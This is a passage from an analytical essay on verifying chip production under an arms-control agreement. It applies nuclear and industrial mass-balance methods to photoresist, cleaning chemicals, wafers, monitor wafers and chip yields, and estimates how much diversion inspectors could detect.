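Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Purer than pure* that many steps in chipmaking remove material, so only some of what a fab buys ends up in the chip. A chemist who took a finished chip apart could learn which films it contains, but not how much resist the fab spun off while making them.

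Other industries have had to account for materials like this. The US Congress ordered the National Research Council's study *Tracking Toxic Substances at Industrial Facilities* (1990) to find out whether records of the chemicals entering and leaving a factory could help check its reported pollution. Its chapter *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* describes two hypothetical factories that each buy 30,000 pounds of the same solvent a year. One makes glue and ships 27,000 pounds of the solvent in its product. The other makes locks and cleans them with the solvent. About 28,000 pounds evaporate, 2,000 pounds leave as waste, and none remains in the locks.

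In a plutonium plant, nearly all the material leaves in the product, where an inspector can measure it. A fab uses up resist in processing wafers, so counting the finished wafers would not reveal how much resist the fab had used unless the inspector already knew how much each wafer takes.

### Why not measure the waste?

In principle, inspectors could also measure the waste and exhaust, then close the balance as they do for plutonium. The National Research Council considered this method, called "engineering mass balance", in which staff measure everything that enters the factory, leaves it or builds up inside. In the study's *Glossary*, "closure" means that the two sides of the balance agree to within measurement error. The cheaper alternative, "materials accounting", relies on records the factory already keeps, such as purchases and shipments, and does not aim for closure.

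The National Research Council concluded that it is almost impossible to completely close a material balance at a complex industrial plant. Even a nearly closed balance may be useless for finding a small flow. One plant made 5 million pounds of ethylene a day, and its balance closed to within 1%, which left 50,000 pounds a day unexplained. The plant's estimated emissions, which monitoring confirmed, were 191 pounds.

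In another case, engineers estimated emissions of methyl compounds from two chemical plants by subtracting recorded outputs from recorded inputs. Inputs were 18,167,000 pounds and outputs were 18,356,000 pounds, so the estimate was minus 189,000 pounds. Standard emission factors gave about 37,000 pounds.

The study's rule, drawn from such cases, is that the smallest quantity in the balance must be at least several times larger than the largest uncertainty in the others. The lock factory meets this rule because its purchases and losses are similar in size. A fab's resist might also meet it if inspectors only wanted to know how much resist becomes waste, but they want to know how much somebody has diverted, which could be 1% of purchases or less. If they could measure the waste only to within 5% (an assumed figure), they could not distinguish such a diversion from measurement error.

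The study did find both methods useful for detecting gross errors, provided that experts interpret the data. It gives the example of two glue factories that each buy 30,000 pounds of solvent, one of which ships 27,000 pounds in its product and the other only 20,000. An environmental regulator might presume that the second factory is inefficient, but an inspector looking for diversion would have to account for the 7,000-pound difference.

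### The consumption account

Without a reliable measurement of the waste, the inspector can compare use with an expected amount:

unexplained use = (opening stock + receipts − closing stock − returns) − sum of (consumption coefficient × declared activity)

The bracketed term at the start is the amount that has left stock. Returns are material sent back to the supplier, including any left in returned containers. The consumption coefficient is the expected use per unit of activity, such as millilitres per wafer pass, and the sum covers every activity that uses the material. Processing undeclared wafers and stealing bottles both raise the unexplained use, because both take material from stock without adding to the declared activity.

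Suppose a fab processes 96,000 wafers a year and applies a liquid cleaning chemical to each wafer 50 times, which makes 4.8 million wafer passes. The coefficient is 2 ml per pass. All the numbers for this chemical, here and below, are assumed. The fab starts the year with 500 litres, receives 10,000, returns 100 and ends with 600, so it has used 9,800 litres. The declared production should have needed 9,600 litres, which leaves 200 litres of unexplained use.

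To judge whether 200 litres is a lot, the inspector needs the standard deviation of unexplained use in a fab that has diverted nothing. Write M for the measured use, A for the number of passes of one kind, k for their coefficient, and v for the standard deviation of the amount used from one pass to the next. The variance then builds up as follows:

1. The errors in stocks, receipts and returns give the variance of M, just as they do in a nuclear account.
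2. The variation between passes adds A × v², if each pass varies independently.
3. An error in k applies to all A passes, so it adds A² × Var(k).

For one activity, this gives:

Var(unexplained use) = Var(M) + A × v² + A² × Var(k)

If there are several activities, the inspector sums the last two terms over all of them. If the coefficients share an error, perhaps because the same faulty flow meter measured them all, the inspector must also add 2 × A₁ × A₂ × Cov(k₁, k₂) for each pair of activities. The formula assumes the declared activity is exact. If it is an estimate, its error adds k² × Var(A) to the variance.

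For the cleaning chemical, the contributions might be:

| Source of error | Assumed size | Effect on the year's total |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring stocks, receipts and returns | 30 litres in total | 30 litres |
| Variation between passes | 10% of each 2 ml dose | 0.4 litres |
| Uncertainty in the coefficient | 2% | 192 litres |

Squaring these, adding them and taking the square root gives a total error of 194 litres, so the gap of 200 litres is unremarkable. Under the 3.29 sigma rule, the detectable diversion is about 640 litres, enough for 6,400 extra wafers. If the coefficient were known exactly, the detectable diversion would be about 100 litres. Better scales would hardly help, because halving the measurement error would only reduce the total error from 194 litres to 193.

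### Why a wrong coefficient is a systematic error

The table shows that a 10% variation between passes matters far less than a 2% error in the coefficient. Some passes use more than 2 ml and some use less, and over 4.8 million passes the differences almost cancel. But if the true average is 2.04 ml and the inspector's figure is 2.00 ml, every pass adds 0.04 ml to the apparent loss, which reaches 192 litres by the end of the year.

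An error in the other direction is more useful to a diverter. If the inspector allows 2.04 ml and the fab needs only 2.00 ml, the operator can remove 192 litres a year and the account will balance exactly.

If inspectors set a new coefficient every quarter and the four errors were independent, the error for the year would fall to 96 litres. Having a separate coefficient for each of 16 recipes that use equal amounts of the chemical would also reduce the error, to 48 litres, because independent errors of 2% would partly cancel. But if all 16 coefficients came from the same faulty flow meter, the error would still be 192 litres.

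A constant error cancels when inspectors compare one period with another. If unexplained use stayed close to 16 litres a month for two years and then rose to 60, they would have reason to ask what had changed, even without knowing the true coefficient. This comparison would not expose an operator who had been diverting the same amount since before the records began.

### The nearest nuclear case

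Nuclear accounts also contain amounts that nobody weighs. A reactor consumes uranium and creates plutonium inside sealed fuel rods. The operator calculates both amounts from records of the heat the reactor has produced and where each fuel assembly has been in the core, and reports them as "nuclear loss" and "nuclear production". For these accounts, the IAEA accepts as source data a "relationship between plutonium produced and power generated", which is a coefficient multiplied by an activity.

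Even here, the coefficient depends on how the operator runs the plant. In *The Role of Monte Carlo Burnup Calculations in Quantifying Plutonium Mass* (2011), Galloway, Tobin and colleagues simulated one type of fuel assembly following three routes through a reactor core, and compared how much plutonium it contained after producing the same amount of energy per tonne of uranium. At 15 gigawatt-days per tonne, the assembly held 2,708 g on one route and 2,499 g on another, a difference of 7.7%. The lower figure came from starting fresh fuel at the edge of the core, which the researchers included as an extreme case. The third route, which was more typical, differed from the first by 1.7%. By 45 gigawatt-days per tonne, all three results were within about 2% of each other.

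The activity figure may also be wrong. US guidance recommends measuring spent fuel to confirm the reactor's record of how much energy the fuel has produced. *Review of Information for Spent Nuclear Fuel Burnup Confirmation* (Bevard, Wagner and colleagues, 2009) examines this practice.

Reactor inspectors, however, can count the fuel assemblies, so they don't need the calculation to notice that one is missing. The plutonium also stays in the fuel, where a reprocessing plant can eventually measure it. Comparing the calculated and measured amounts revealed the 206 kg gap at Tokai. A fab can't go back and measure the resist it used last year, so an error in its coefficient could go undetected for years.

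### How inspectors could set a coefficient

The easiest source is design data. Each machine follows a recipe that specifies how much of a material to dispense or how long to let a gas flow, and an inspector could multiply that setting by the number of passes. However, the setting leaves out leaks, spills and flushing, and may differ from what the machine delivers. Recipes are also among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets. Roussilhe and colleagues found very few public details of them, and note that how fabs use a given element can differ considerably between companies and generations of chip. An inspector therefore couldn't take a coefficient from one fab and apply it to another.

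To test the settings, the inspector would weigh a container, watch the fab process a known number of wafers, and weigh the container again. In the cleaning example, 2,500 passes would use about 5 litres, and the variation between passes would add only a 0.2% error to the average. According to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management*, modern coating machines record spin speed, resist thickness and baking temperature, so the inspector could check that the run resembled ordinary production. But the thickness only shows how much resist stayed on the wafer, and most of the resist the fab dispenses spins off.

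The larger problem is that the run may not be typical. A machine that staff have just serviced, running without interruption while an inspector watches, may use less material than it does in an average week. The IAEA has a similar difficulty with hold-up, the material that remains in a plant's pipes and filters after shutdown. It relies mainly on models of each plant or piece of equipment, and accepts that these are less accurate than normal measurements. Operators can improve the models using the material they recover when they change filters, clean equipment or dismantle a similar plant. Inspectors at a fab could likewise weigh what comes out of a machine whenever staff open it for maintenance.

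Past records would capture a fab's ordinary waste. If a fab has several years of purchases, stocks and production figures, a statistician can estimate the average use per pass and how much it varies from month to month. That variation would include sources of error that nobody had thought of, which the other two methods would miss. But the average would also include any diversion that took place while the fab was compiling the records. Inspectors would probably want all three methods, and a large disagreement between them would itself need explaining. (An operator could also falsify any of them deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

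One coefficient per material will rarely be enough, because some use does not depend on the number of wafers. *Materials Accounting*, a set of slides from the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI) in Massachusetts, gives the example of a machine that cleans parts with solvent. Each kind of solvent loss has its own measure of activity, such as the machine's running hours, the number of parts or the number of batches.

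The same approach changes the account for the cleaning chemical. Suppose wafers use only 1.75 ml per pass, or 8,400 litres a year, and the fab uses the other 1,200 litres a year for monthly flushes of its machines, however busy the machines are. At full production, a single coefficient of 2 ml gives the correct total of 9,600 litres. If production falls by a quarter, the single coefficient predicts 7,200 litres, but the fab uses 7,500. The inspector sees 300 litres missing, although nobody has taken any.

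### What makes coefficients drift

Even a carefully measured coefficient will go out of date, for several reasons:

- **New recipes.** Engineers adjust recipes to improve yield or save material. If a new nozzle cuts the dose by 5% and the coefficient stays the same, the operator gains a 5% allowance that the fab no longer needs.
- **Product mix.** Different chips need different numbers of steps. Suppose that half the wafers in the example need 40 passes and half need 60, so that the average is 50. If the longer process grows to 70% of production, the average rises to 54. A coefficient per wafer would then be 8% too low, and about 770 litres would appear to be missing over the year. This is more than the detectable diversion.
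- **Early production.** While a process is new, engineers run more test wafers and repeat more steps that have gone wrong. Use per finished wafer then falls as they solve the problems, so a coefficient from the first months would be too generous later.
- **Maintenance.** After opening a machine, staff may flush its pipes and run monitor wafers before they return it to production. These activities use material without adding to the number of finished wafers.

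Inspectors could avoid much of the drift from product mix by counting passes through each recipe instead of finished wafers. They could also count monitor wafers and flushes separately. But every extra activity needs its own coefficient and declared total, and inspectors must be able to check both. They would also learn more about how the company makes its chips. As a compromise, inspectors could group similar recipes, calibrate a few from each group, and recalibrate whenever the operator reported a significant change. This would follow the IAEA's sampling method, which sorts material into groups with similar properties and checks some of each.

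### Where to draw the boundary

The inspectors also have to decide which buildings and machines belong in the account. TURI describes drawing an "invisible envelope" around a production unit and recording everything that crosses it. A sensible start for a fab would be to separate the warehouse from the production floor, much as the IAEA may separate the parts of a nuclear plant that handle discrete items from those that handle loose material. The warehouse would have an item account for sealed containers, blank wafers and stored masks. A consumption account would begin when staff connected a container to a machine.

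Inspectors could divide the production floor further. If the cleaning chemical went to four groups of machines in equal amounts, a 2% coefficient error would be 48 litres for each group. Ignoring measurement error, inspectors could detect a loss of about 160 litres from one group, compared with about 640 litres for the whole floor. The operator could respond by taking 40 litres from each group instead of 160 from one. Four separate tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would also raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19% if their errors were independent.

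Baker outlines a hypothetical system in which fabs report their cutting-edge AI chips and chipmaking machines, and monitors at the perimeter look for chips, machines and construction items. To account for consumed materials, the monitors would also have to look for bottles and cylinders, including supposedly empty ones.

The two SMIC fabs with a shared wafer track show how hard it may be to find the perimeter. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) say in the SemiAnalysis report *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that the restricted building works on advanced chips, and that its neighbour can import many foreign machines because it officially runs only older processes. They strongly suspect that the buildings share work, based on the physical connection and the commercial incentive, but they give no count of the wafers that cross.

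Suppose each building has its own account for the cleaning chemical, with the same figures as the example fab. Over a year, 20,000 wafers declared by the first building cross the track halfway through processing and receive their last 25 passes in the second. If nobody records the crossings, the first building will appear to have used 1,000 litres too little and the second 1,000 litres too much. Inspectors will see two large discrepancies and might suspect the second building of making undeclared wafers.

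They could prevent this by putting a counter on the track and assigning each pass to the building where it happened. Or they could combine the buildings into one account, which nuclear rules allow for separate sites. The transfers would then cancel, but the error would grow. Two coefficient errors of 192 litres would combine to 272 litres if they were independent, or 384 litres if both buildings used the same wrong coefficient. A joint account also could not show which building had done the work, which would matter if the agreement allowed advanced chips in only one of them. It would probably be best to count wafers on the track, keep separate accounts, and add them together as a check.

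Neighbouring fabs may have no visible connection. Patel and colleagues describe Pengjin building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced chips that is under US restrictions. They place Pengjin in a network of fabs that the Chinese technology company Huawei controls. A van could carry wafers or resist between the two sites in minutes. One possible rule for such cases, from the *Glossary* of the 1990 study, is to treat buildings on adjacent sites as one facility if the same person owns and operates them, or if their owners are under common control. To apply this rule to Pengjin and PXW, inspectors would have to establish who controls each company before counting anything.

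## The wafer and chip account

An inspector can count a fab's wafers in and out with almost no measurement error. It is harder to check the operator's claims about which wafers were scrap and which chips were defective.

### The lines of the account

| Line | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Bare stock | Blank wafers in the warehouse |
| Wafer starts | Blank wafers that entered the production sequence during the period |
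| Wafers in process | Unfinished wafers on the production floor on the day of the stocktaking |
| Wafers out | Finished wafers that left the sequence |
| Scrap | Started wafers that the fab broke, contaminated or processed wrongly |
| Monitor wafers | Wafers that test or condition the machines |
| Reclaimed wafers | Used monitor wafers that someone has stripped and polished for another use |

Leaving monitor wafers aside for now, the balance for product wafers is:

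in process at the start + wafer starts = wafers out + scrap + in process at the end

Take a large fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month. All the numbers for this fab, here and below, are assumed. Its account for one year is:

150,000 + 600,000 = 585,000 + 12,000 + 153,000

Both sides come to 750,000, so no wafer is missing.

The fab has so many unfinished wafers because chips take months to make. Leading-edge 2-nanometre chips typically take 120 days, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, is aiming for 50 days and promises 15 for urgent batches. An older rule of thumb, from Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, is 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer.

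At 600,000 starts a year, 150,000 wafers in process correspond to a production time of 91 days. A production time of 120 days would mean about 197,000 wafers in process, and 50 days about 82,000. Inspectors can use this relationship as a rough check. If the operator reports far more unfinished wafers than the production time implies, some of them may exist only in the records.

Fast production would make the stocktaking less useful. If inspectors counted the wafers in process once a month, a 15-day batch could start and finish between two visits. To detect it, they would have to notice that blank wafers were missing from the stock.

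The example fab scraps 2% of the wafers it starts. Chipmakers call the share that survives the "line yield". McKinsey's *Taking the next leap forward in semiconductor yield improvement* distinguishes this from the "die yield", the share of dies (single chips before packaging) that work. Chipmakers rarely publish their line yields, and a real fab's scrap rate could be well above or below 2%.

### Counting wafers one by one

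Fabs already have most of what an inspector would need for the count. They scribe an identification mark into each product wafer, move the wafers in numbered batches called lots, and record each lot's progress in software.

Some plants go further. UTAC's *Public Site Security Target* (2025) describes the procedures at a Singapore plant that adds metal contacts, or bumps, to other companies' wafers of security chips. Staff check each delivery against its packing list, scan its barcode, and give each production job a lot number that they can trace from start to finish. Under a policy called "zero balancing", they account for every working and defective device at each production step. UTAC lists theft by outsiders and collusion by staff among the threats, and scrap control among the defences.

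This is a working item account, but UTAC has good reason to keep it accurate because its customers own the wafers and know how many they sent. A fab operator hiding wafers from an inspector could give two wafers the same number so that only one appeared in the records. To catch this, inspectors would have to read the marks on wafers in different parts of the fab at the same time and look for duplicates.

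Even an imperfect count would be precise. If each count of the wafers in process had a standard error of 10 wafers, sigma MUF would be 14 wafers, and the detectable diversion under the 3.29 sigma rule would be 47 wafers, or less than 0.01% of the year's starts.

Chips can have serial numbers too. nacicankaya's Substack post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes the electronic chip ID, a number that the manufacturer burns into tiny fuses on each chip during wafer testing. It typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. A blown fuse is hard to restore, so a smuggler might corrupt the number but would struggle to replace it with one of their choice.

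If inspectors found an undeclared chip in a data centre, they could use the number in its fuses to trace it to its wafer. If the operator had reported that wafer as scrap, the match would be strong evidence of diversion. But the manufacturer writes the numbers, so an operator planning a diversion could leave the fuses blank or burn in a false number.

The post's main proposal is that TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its chip records. This would expose later changes to the records, but not entries that were false from the start. nacicankaya calls false first entries a "somewhat contrived" threat, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That is reasonable for chips that already exist, but an agreement limiting production would give governments a reason to want secret chips, and the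 records would also cover chips made after that.

### Finished wafers in the scrap

Now suppose the operator of the example fab diverts 600 finished wafers and records them as scrap. The account becomes:

150,000 + 600,000 = 584,400 + 12,600 + 153,000

It still balances. The only visible change is that the scrap rate has risen from 2.0% to 2.1%.

Whether inspectors would notice depends on how much the scrap rate normally varies. If each wafer had an independent 2% chance of failing, the yearly total would have a standard deviation of only 108 wafers, and an extra 600 would stand out. But one faulty machine can ruin many wafers at once. If the fab always lost whole lots of 25, the standard deviation would be 542 wafers and the detectable diversion about 1,800. The underlying rate may also change as engineers introduce new processes. If it typically varied by 0.2 percentage points from year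 to year, the detectable diversion would rise to about 4,300 wafers.

That is about 90 times the figure for counting error alone. Better counting would not reduce it, because the inspector knows how many wafers left the production sequence and is unsure only about which ones were really scrap.

### The contaminated resist of 2019

An accident can also ruin far more wafers than a 600-wafer diversion would remove. On 19 January 2019, TSMC discovered that unqualified photoresist had contaminated wafers in one of its Taiwanese fabs, according to its annual report. TSMC (2019) explained in a statement that February that the supplier's process had treated a component of the resist abnormally, forming a foreign polymer. The company noticed the damage only when the wafers' yields departed from normal. It then decided to scrap more wafers than it had first estimated, and expected to lose about US$550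 million of revenue that quarter, which it planned to recover in the next.

The statement does not give the number of wafers. AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* mentions media reports of 10,000 to 30,000, which TSMC never confirmed. The real number may have been higher, since US$550 million would correspond to 110,000 wafers at an assumed price of US$5,000 each.

Even losses within the reported range would raise the example fab's scrap rate from 2.0% to between 3.7% and 7.0%. An operator could include 600 diverted wafers in the losses from such an incident and blame them on the same bad resist. An honest operator may also need to revise the total after the first report, as TSMC did when it raised its figure.

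Inspectors could also test the remaining resist and check which lots had used it. TSMC arranged replacements with each affected customer, so the customers should have known how many wafers they were missing. But inspectors would need to see the wafers to find out whether the fab had scrapped every one on the list.

### Keeping and destroying scrap

The simplest remedy is to make the operator keep all scrap until an inspector has examined it. A year's scrap from the example fab would fill about 500 boxes of 25 wafers, which would fit in one room.

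An operator who had diverted 600 wafers would then have to put 600 substitutes in the boxes, which would make up 4.8% of the 12,600 wafers. If inspectors chose 62 wafers at random and could recognise any substitute, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Without the stored wafers, they could not reliably detect even a diversion several times as large.

The operator could disguise a substitute by scribing the missing wafer's number onto another disc, so inspectors would read the mark and also check whether the wafer had the right circuits for the step where it supposedly failed, and whether it had the reported fault. A blank disc would fail these checks immediately. A partly processed wafer might pass a quick look, so inspectors would need to cut some wafers open and examine the layers underneath.

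Broken wafers are harder to account for, because a box of fragments is more like the loose material in a nuclear plant than a set of items. Inspectors could weigh the fragments. A whole 300 mm wafer of the standard 0.775 mm thickness weighs about 128 g, so the remains of 100 wafers should weigh nearly 13 kg. Inspectors would still have to check that the fragments came from the wafers in question.

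Stored scrap also carries a risk, because a wafer rejected for one fault may still hold working chips that someone could remove after the inspectors leave. Once the inspectors have finished with the wafers, they should therefore watch the operator destroy them.

Fabs that make security chips already destroy scrap under controlled conditions. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2025), lists "Scrap destruction" among the certified services of two facilities of the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. TSMC's *Information Security* describes a similar certification that covers scrap. A customer can learn from these certificates that the fab has suitable procedures. An arms-control inspector would want to watch the destruction in person, because the operator who runs the procedures is also the party under suspicion.

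Destroying scrap would cost the operator money, since scrap has other uses. TSMC has worked with suppliers to turn scrap wafers into dummy dies, blank pieces of silicon that support the structure of advanced chip packages. It used to cut these from new wafers, and puts the benefit of the change at NT$746 million. The process involves screening, grinding and cleaning. Inspectors might not have to forbid it, since they could check the wafers before grinding and watch until the circuits were gone.

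### Monitor wafers

An operator could hide even more wafers among those used to test the machines. In a typical test, described by Semiconductor Digest, staff inspect a bare wafer, run it through one machine and inspect it again. Any new defects must have come from that machine. The wafer isn't counted in either the starts or the wafers out.

Advanced fabs use these wafers in large numbers. Phoenix Silicon, a Taiwanese company that reclaims used wafers, told investors in June 2025 that a chipmaker needs about 2.7 reclaimed wafers to produce one 2-nanometre wafer and two to produce one 3-nanometre wafer, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Phoenix attributes the high demand to the more delicate processing and extra equipment tests that advanced chips need, according to an earlier Taipei Times (2025) report. The company has an interest in high figures because it sells reclaimed wafers and was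 explaining its plans to expand. But even half as many reclaimed wafers would far exceed the number of wafers likely to be scrapped.

At two per product wafer, the example fab would use monitor wafers 1.2 million times a year, or 100 times for every wafer it scrapped. The same disc can count several times, because fabs have it polished and use it again. Suppose each lasts for eight uses. The fab then needs 150,000 new monitor wafers a year, and its bare-stock account might be:

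40,000 in stock + 760,000 received = 600,000 starts + 150,000 new monitor wafers + 50,000 in stock

The operator could take 600 of the 150,000 monitor wafers, turn them into undeclared products, and use the rest an average of 8.03 times each instead of 8.00. No number in this account would change, but the operator would have to explain why 600 fewer worn-out wafers left the fab, perhaps by reporting the missing wafers as broken.

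The silicon itself would not prevent this. Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008), written by members of an industry research programme, describes non-product wafers as almost the same quality as production wafers. Fabs use cheaper test wafers to save money, as Chamness explains in *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast*, but a dishonest operator could buy the best grade and declare it as test stock.

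The 2008 article also found that staff handled non-product wafers by hand and barely tracked them, although the same fabs tracked product wafers automatically. Staff reused them, sent them out for polishing, or moved them to less demanding tests, often without a full history. Fabs may well have improved since then. The article's recommendations, which aimed to save money, would also suit an inspector:

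- Give every monitor wafer the same kind of mark as a product wafer, and keep that number for its whole life.
- Record its uses, its thickness and the number of times someone has reclaimed it.
- Have the reclaim supplier scribe the same number in the same place after polishing.

Thickness would be a useful check because polishing removes silicon. If the operator discarded a supposedly worn-out wafer at full thickness, inspectors could ask why. The new mark is a weaker check, because the reclaim supplier could put an old number on a different wafer. Inspectors would therefore need to extend the account to the supplier's plant. They would also need to open the boxes that travel between the two sites, because a box of finished product wafers looks much like a box of used monitor wafers from the outside.

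### One percentage point of yield

Even if inspectors solved all these problems and knew that exactly 585,000 finished wafers left the fab, they would still need to know how many working chips were on them.

*A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives 72 H100 chips per 300 mm wafer. The example fab puts 60 large chips on each wafer, and for simplicity all its wafers carry the same design. It therefore makes 35.1 million chips a year, including the ones that fail.

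If half the chips on each wafer work, each wafer has 30 working chips and the total is 17.55 million. If the operator then declares a yield of 49% instead of 50%, the account omits 351,000 working chips even though no wafers are missing. To get that many chips by diverting whole wafers, the operator would have to take 11,700 of them, nearly as many as the fab scraps in a year.

A one-point difference in yield is easy to explain innocently. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of course notes from Berkeley, starts with tiny physical defects such as particles, scratches and pinholes. If they fall independently across the wafer, the chance that a chip has none is:

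yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. For an assumed area of 8 cm², a yield of 50% implies a D of 0.087. An operator could explain a drop in yield to 49% by claiming that D had risen by about 3%.

Real defects tend to cluster. If several land on the same chip, they ruin only one chip between them and leave others intact, so the simple formula underestimates the yield of large chips. Leachman gives several alternatives, which predict different yields from the same average number of defects:

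| Model | How the defect density varies | Yield for the 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | It does not vary | 50% |
| Murphy | Values near the average are the most common | 52% |
| Seeds | Low values are common and very high ones rare | 59% |

The gap between the lowest and highest predictions is 9 percentage points, or more than 3 million chips at the example fab. Even an inspector who knew the exact defect density could therefore not calculate the yield accurately enough. Engineers choose between the models by fitting them to a fab's own test data, which the inspector is trying to verify.

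Defects are only one cause of failure. Films are often uneven near the edge of a wafer, which spoils the chips there. A machine may drift out of control and damage a few lots. Small variations in the transistors can make a chip with no physical defect miss its speed or voltage targets, as IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* explains.

The definition of a working chip also matters. Designers of large processors include spare parts and disable the faulty ones, so a damaged chip may still be good enough to sell. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) reports that 85.88% of the chips in a production run for a particle detector were fully functional, and that counting those with minor faults raised the yield to 89.94%. At the example fab, that four-point difference would amount to 1.4 million chips. The ABCStar team had expected more than 90% to be fully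 functional, based on similar chips from the same manufacturing process. It used the failed chips to practise gluing and wiring, so even rejects can end up somewhere an inspector would not expect.

A forecast from early production can be much further out. *Quality Assurance and Quality Control of the 26 m² SiPM production* (2024) covers light sensors for a dark-matter experiment. Pre-production wafers had suggested a yield of 80%, but the production wafers reached 93.2%, with a spread of 2.5 points. Over 585,000 wafers, the spread between individual wafers would hardly matter if it were independent, but a 13-point error in the expected yield would remain in full. So would the much smaller error that an operator might introduce on purpose. (Light sensors are much simpler than AI processors, whose yields may behave differently.)

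### What test records could prove

Since inspectors can't predict the yield, they would have to check the tests themselves. A wafer map records whether the chip at each position on the wafer passed or failed. Leachman uses maps from 755 wafers to separate different kinds of loss. The average yield was 43.1%, but the best position on the wafer reached 57%. Losses were heavy at the edge and in the very centre. After allowing for such patterns and for occasional bad lots, Leachman estimates that random defects alone would have given a yield of 51.8%.

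These patterns would make crude falsification risky. If an operator reported a week of low yield, the machines' maintenance records should show a matching fault. If the rejected chips came mainly from positions on the wafer that normally had high yield, inspectors could ask what had changed. They could also compare products, since a fab that makes small phone chips and large AI chips by the same process should have similar defect densities for both. An unusually high figure for the AI chips would need explaining.

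A careful operator could avoid all these signs by choosing working chips at random and recording them as failures. On the map, these chips would look like a slightly higher rate of random defects. The operator would also need convincing electrical results for each one, but could copy them from chips that had really failed.

Inspectors would have a much better chance of detecting the diversion if they could examine the rejects, as with scrapped wafers. In the example, the operator declares 17.9 million failures, of which 351,000 (2%) are working chips that have gone elsewhere. If the operator has replaced them with other pieces of silicon, a random sample of 152 rejects would have a 95% chance of including at least one substitute, though inspectors would still have to recognise it.

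That condition is harder to meet for chips than for wafers. A dead chip may not respond when an inspector tries to read its electronic ID. The operator could also replace a diverted AI chip with a real reject from an earlier period, unless inspectors had seen the fab destroy all the earlier rejects. One solution would be to leave rejects on the film that holds the wafer during cutting, so that each one kept its position. Inspectors could then look for empty places, match the remaining chips to the wafer map and retest a sample.

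The same checks would have to continue after the wafer test. According to IAPS, packaged chips go through a final functional test and a period at extreme temperatures and voltages, often at a different company's plant. An operator could record a working chip as a failure during these tests too. Inspectors would need to follow chips from one plant to the next and keep a separate count of rejects at each stage.

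### How chip designers guard against overproduction

Companies that design chips but have no fabs face a commercial version of this problem. They send their designs to a contract manufacturer, which could make extra chips and sell them privately, a practice the industry calls overbuilding.

*ICtoken* (2024) proposes a defence against overbuilding in which the design's owner registers every legitimate chip after fabrication and records each later transfer. Overbuilt chips would have no entry under the owner's name, so nobody could sell them as the original brand. The system also uses active hardware metering, which locks each chip until the design's owner unlocks it, so an overbuilt chip would not work even if someone registered it under another brand.

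Designers also check on their manufacturers. TSMC reports that it answered security questionnaires from 21 customers in 2023 and passed reviews by six of them. Ten of its fabs had a high-level security certification from BSI by February 2024. At UTAC's plant in Singapore, the customer controls the server that assigns serial numbers to its chips, and UTAC provides only the isolated network and the physical security. An inspectorate could copy this arrangement and issue the numbers itself, so an operator could not register a chip without declaring it.

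*Silicon Provenance* (2026), from the trade association SEMI, summarises a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD, who argues for a traceable record from raw wafer to finished device, with third-party audits. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues also favour neutral verification authorities in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026). They conclude that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips.

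Most of these defences depend on the designer and the manufacturer having different interests. A designer loses money when a fab makes extra chips, so it has a reason to look for them. Under an arms-control agreement, the government might want the extra chips and could pressure both companies. The designer could then unlock the undeclared chips or confirm a false yield.

An inspectorate that held the unlocking codes itself would be harder to evade. The operator could still record good chips as rejects, but those chips would not work until it declared them. The two companies could make a version of the chip without the lock, but they would have to change the circuit design and therefore at least one of the masks.

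## Photoresist and mask accounts

Undeclared wafers also need photoresist and masks. Resist use rises with every extra wafer, but the amount each wafer needs is hard to establish. Masks are easy to count, but a single mask can print hundreds of thousands of wafers.

### From the bottle to the drain

Resist arrives at the fab in sealed containers. *Liner-based liquid storage and dispensing systems with empty detection capability* (Hovinen, Kingery and colleagues, 2015) describes one design, a plastic bag inside a rigid shell. Pressure on the bag pushes the liquid out. A pump then sends it through a fine filter to a nozzle, which releases a small puddle onto the wafer. The coating machine, called a track, spins the wafer until a thin, even film covers it.

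Most of the resist flies off the edge of the wafer during spin coating. Chris Mack of Fractilia, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Improving EUV Process Efficiency*, puts the loss at 70% to 90%. Peterson (1999), in *VOC Emissions Reduction from Photolithographic Processes*, gave 97% to 99% for older processes. According to Peterson, fabs couldn't reuse this resist because some of its solvent had evaporated and it might be contaminated.

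The film on the wafer soon becomes waste too. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFAS Release Mapping from Semiconductor Manufacturing Photolithography Processes* (2023) follows it through the fab. Solvent may strip a thin ring from the wafer's edge and carry it to a waste tank. Developer dissolves about half the film on an average layer and usually drains to wastewater. After etching, a plasma typically turns the remainder into gas. To measure this waste, an inspector would have to find small amounts of resist in three streams, all mixed with other chemicals.

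Dispensing very different amounts of resist can produce the same film. According to Mack, the film's thickness depends on the spin speed and the resist's viscosity. Peterson compared a single dispense of about 5 ml with a two-step method that needed only 2 ml, and the films were equally thick and uniform. A 40-nanometre film on a 300 mm wafer has a volume of about 0.003 ml, less than 1% of what even an economical fab dispenses.

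### How much resist a coating takes

Fabs have reduced this amount considerably from Peterson's 5 ml for a 200 mm wafer. Li, Lehmann and Greene tested six nozzle widths with resists of different viscosities (*Evaluation of photo resist coating performance of small dispense nozzle size*, 2005). They found that 0.4 to 0.5 ml per coating was enough for thin resists, with a viscosity below about ten times that of water, but thicker resists needed 0.9 to 1.0 ml. They then tried 0.4 and 0.5 ml in a working fab that normally used 0.6 to 0.75 ml (*Stability of photo resist coating performance of small dispense nozzle size*, 2006).

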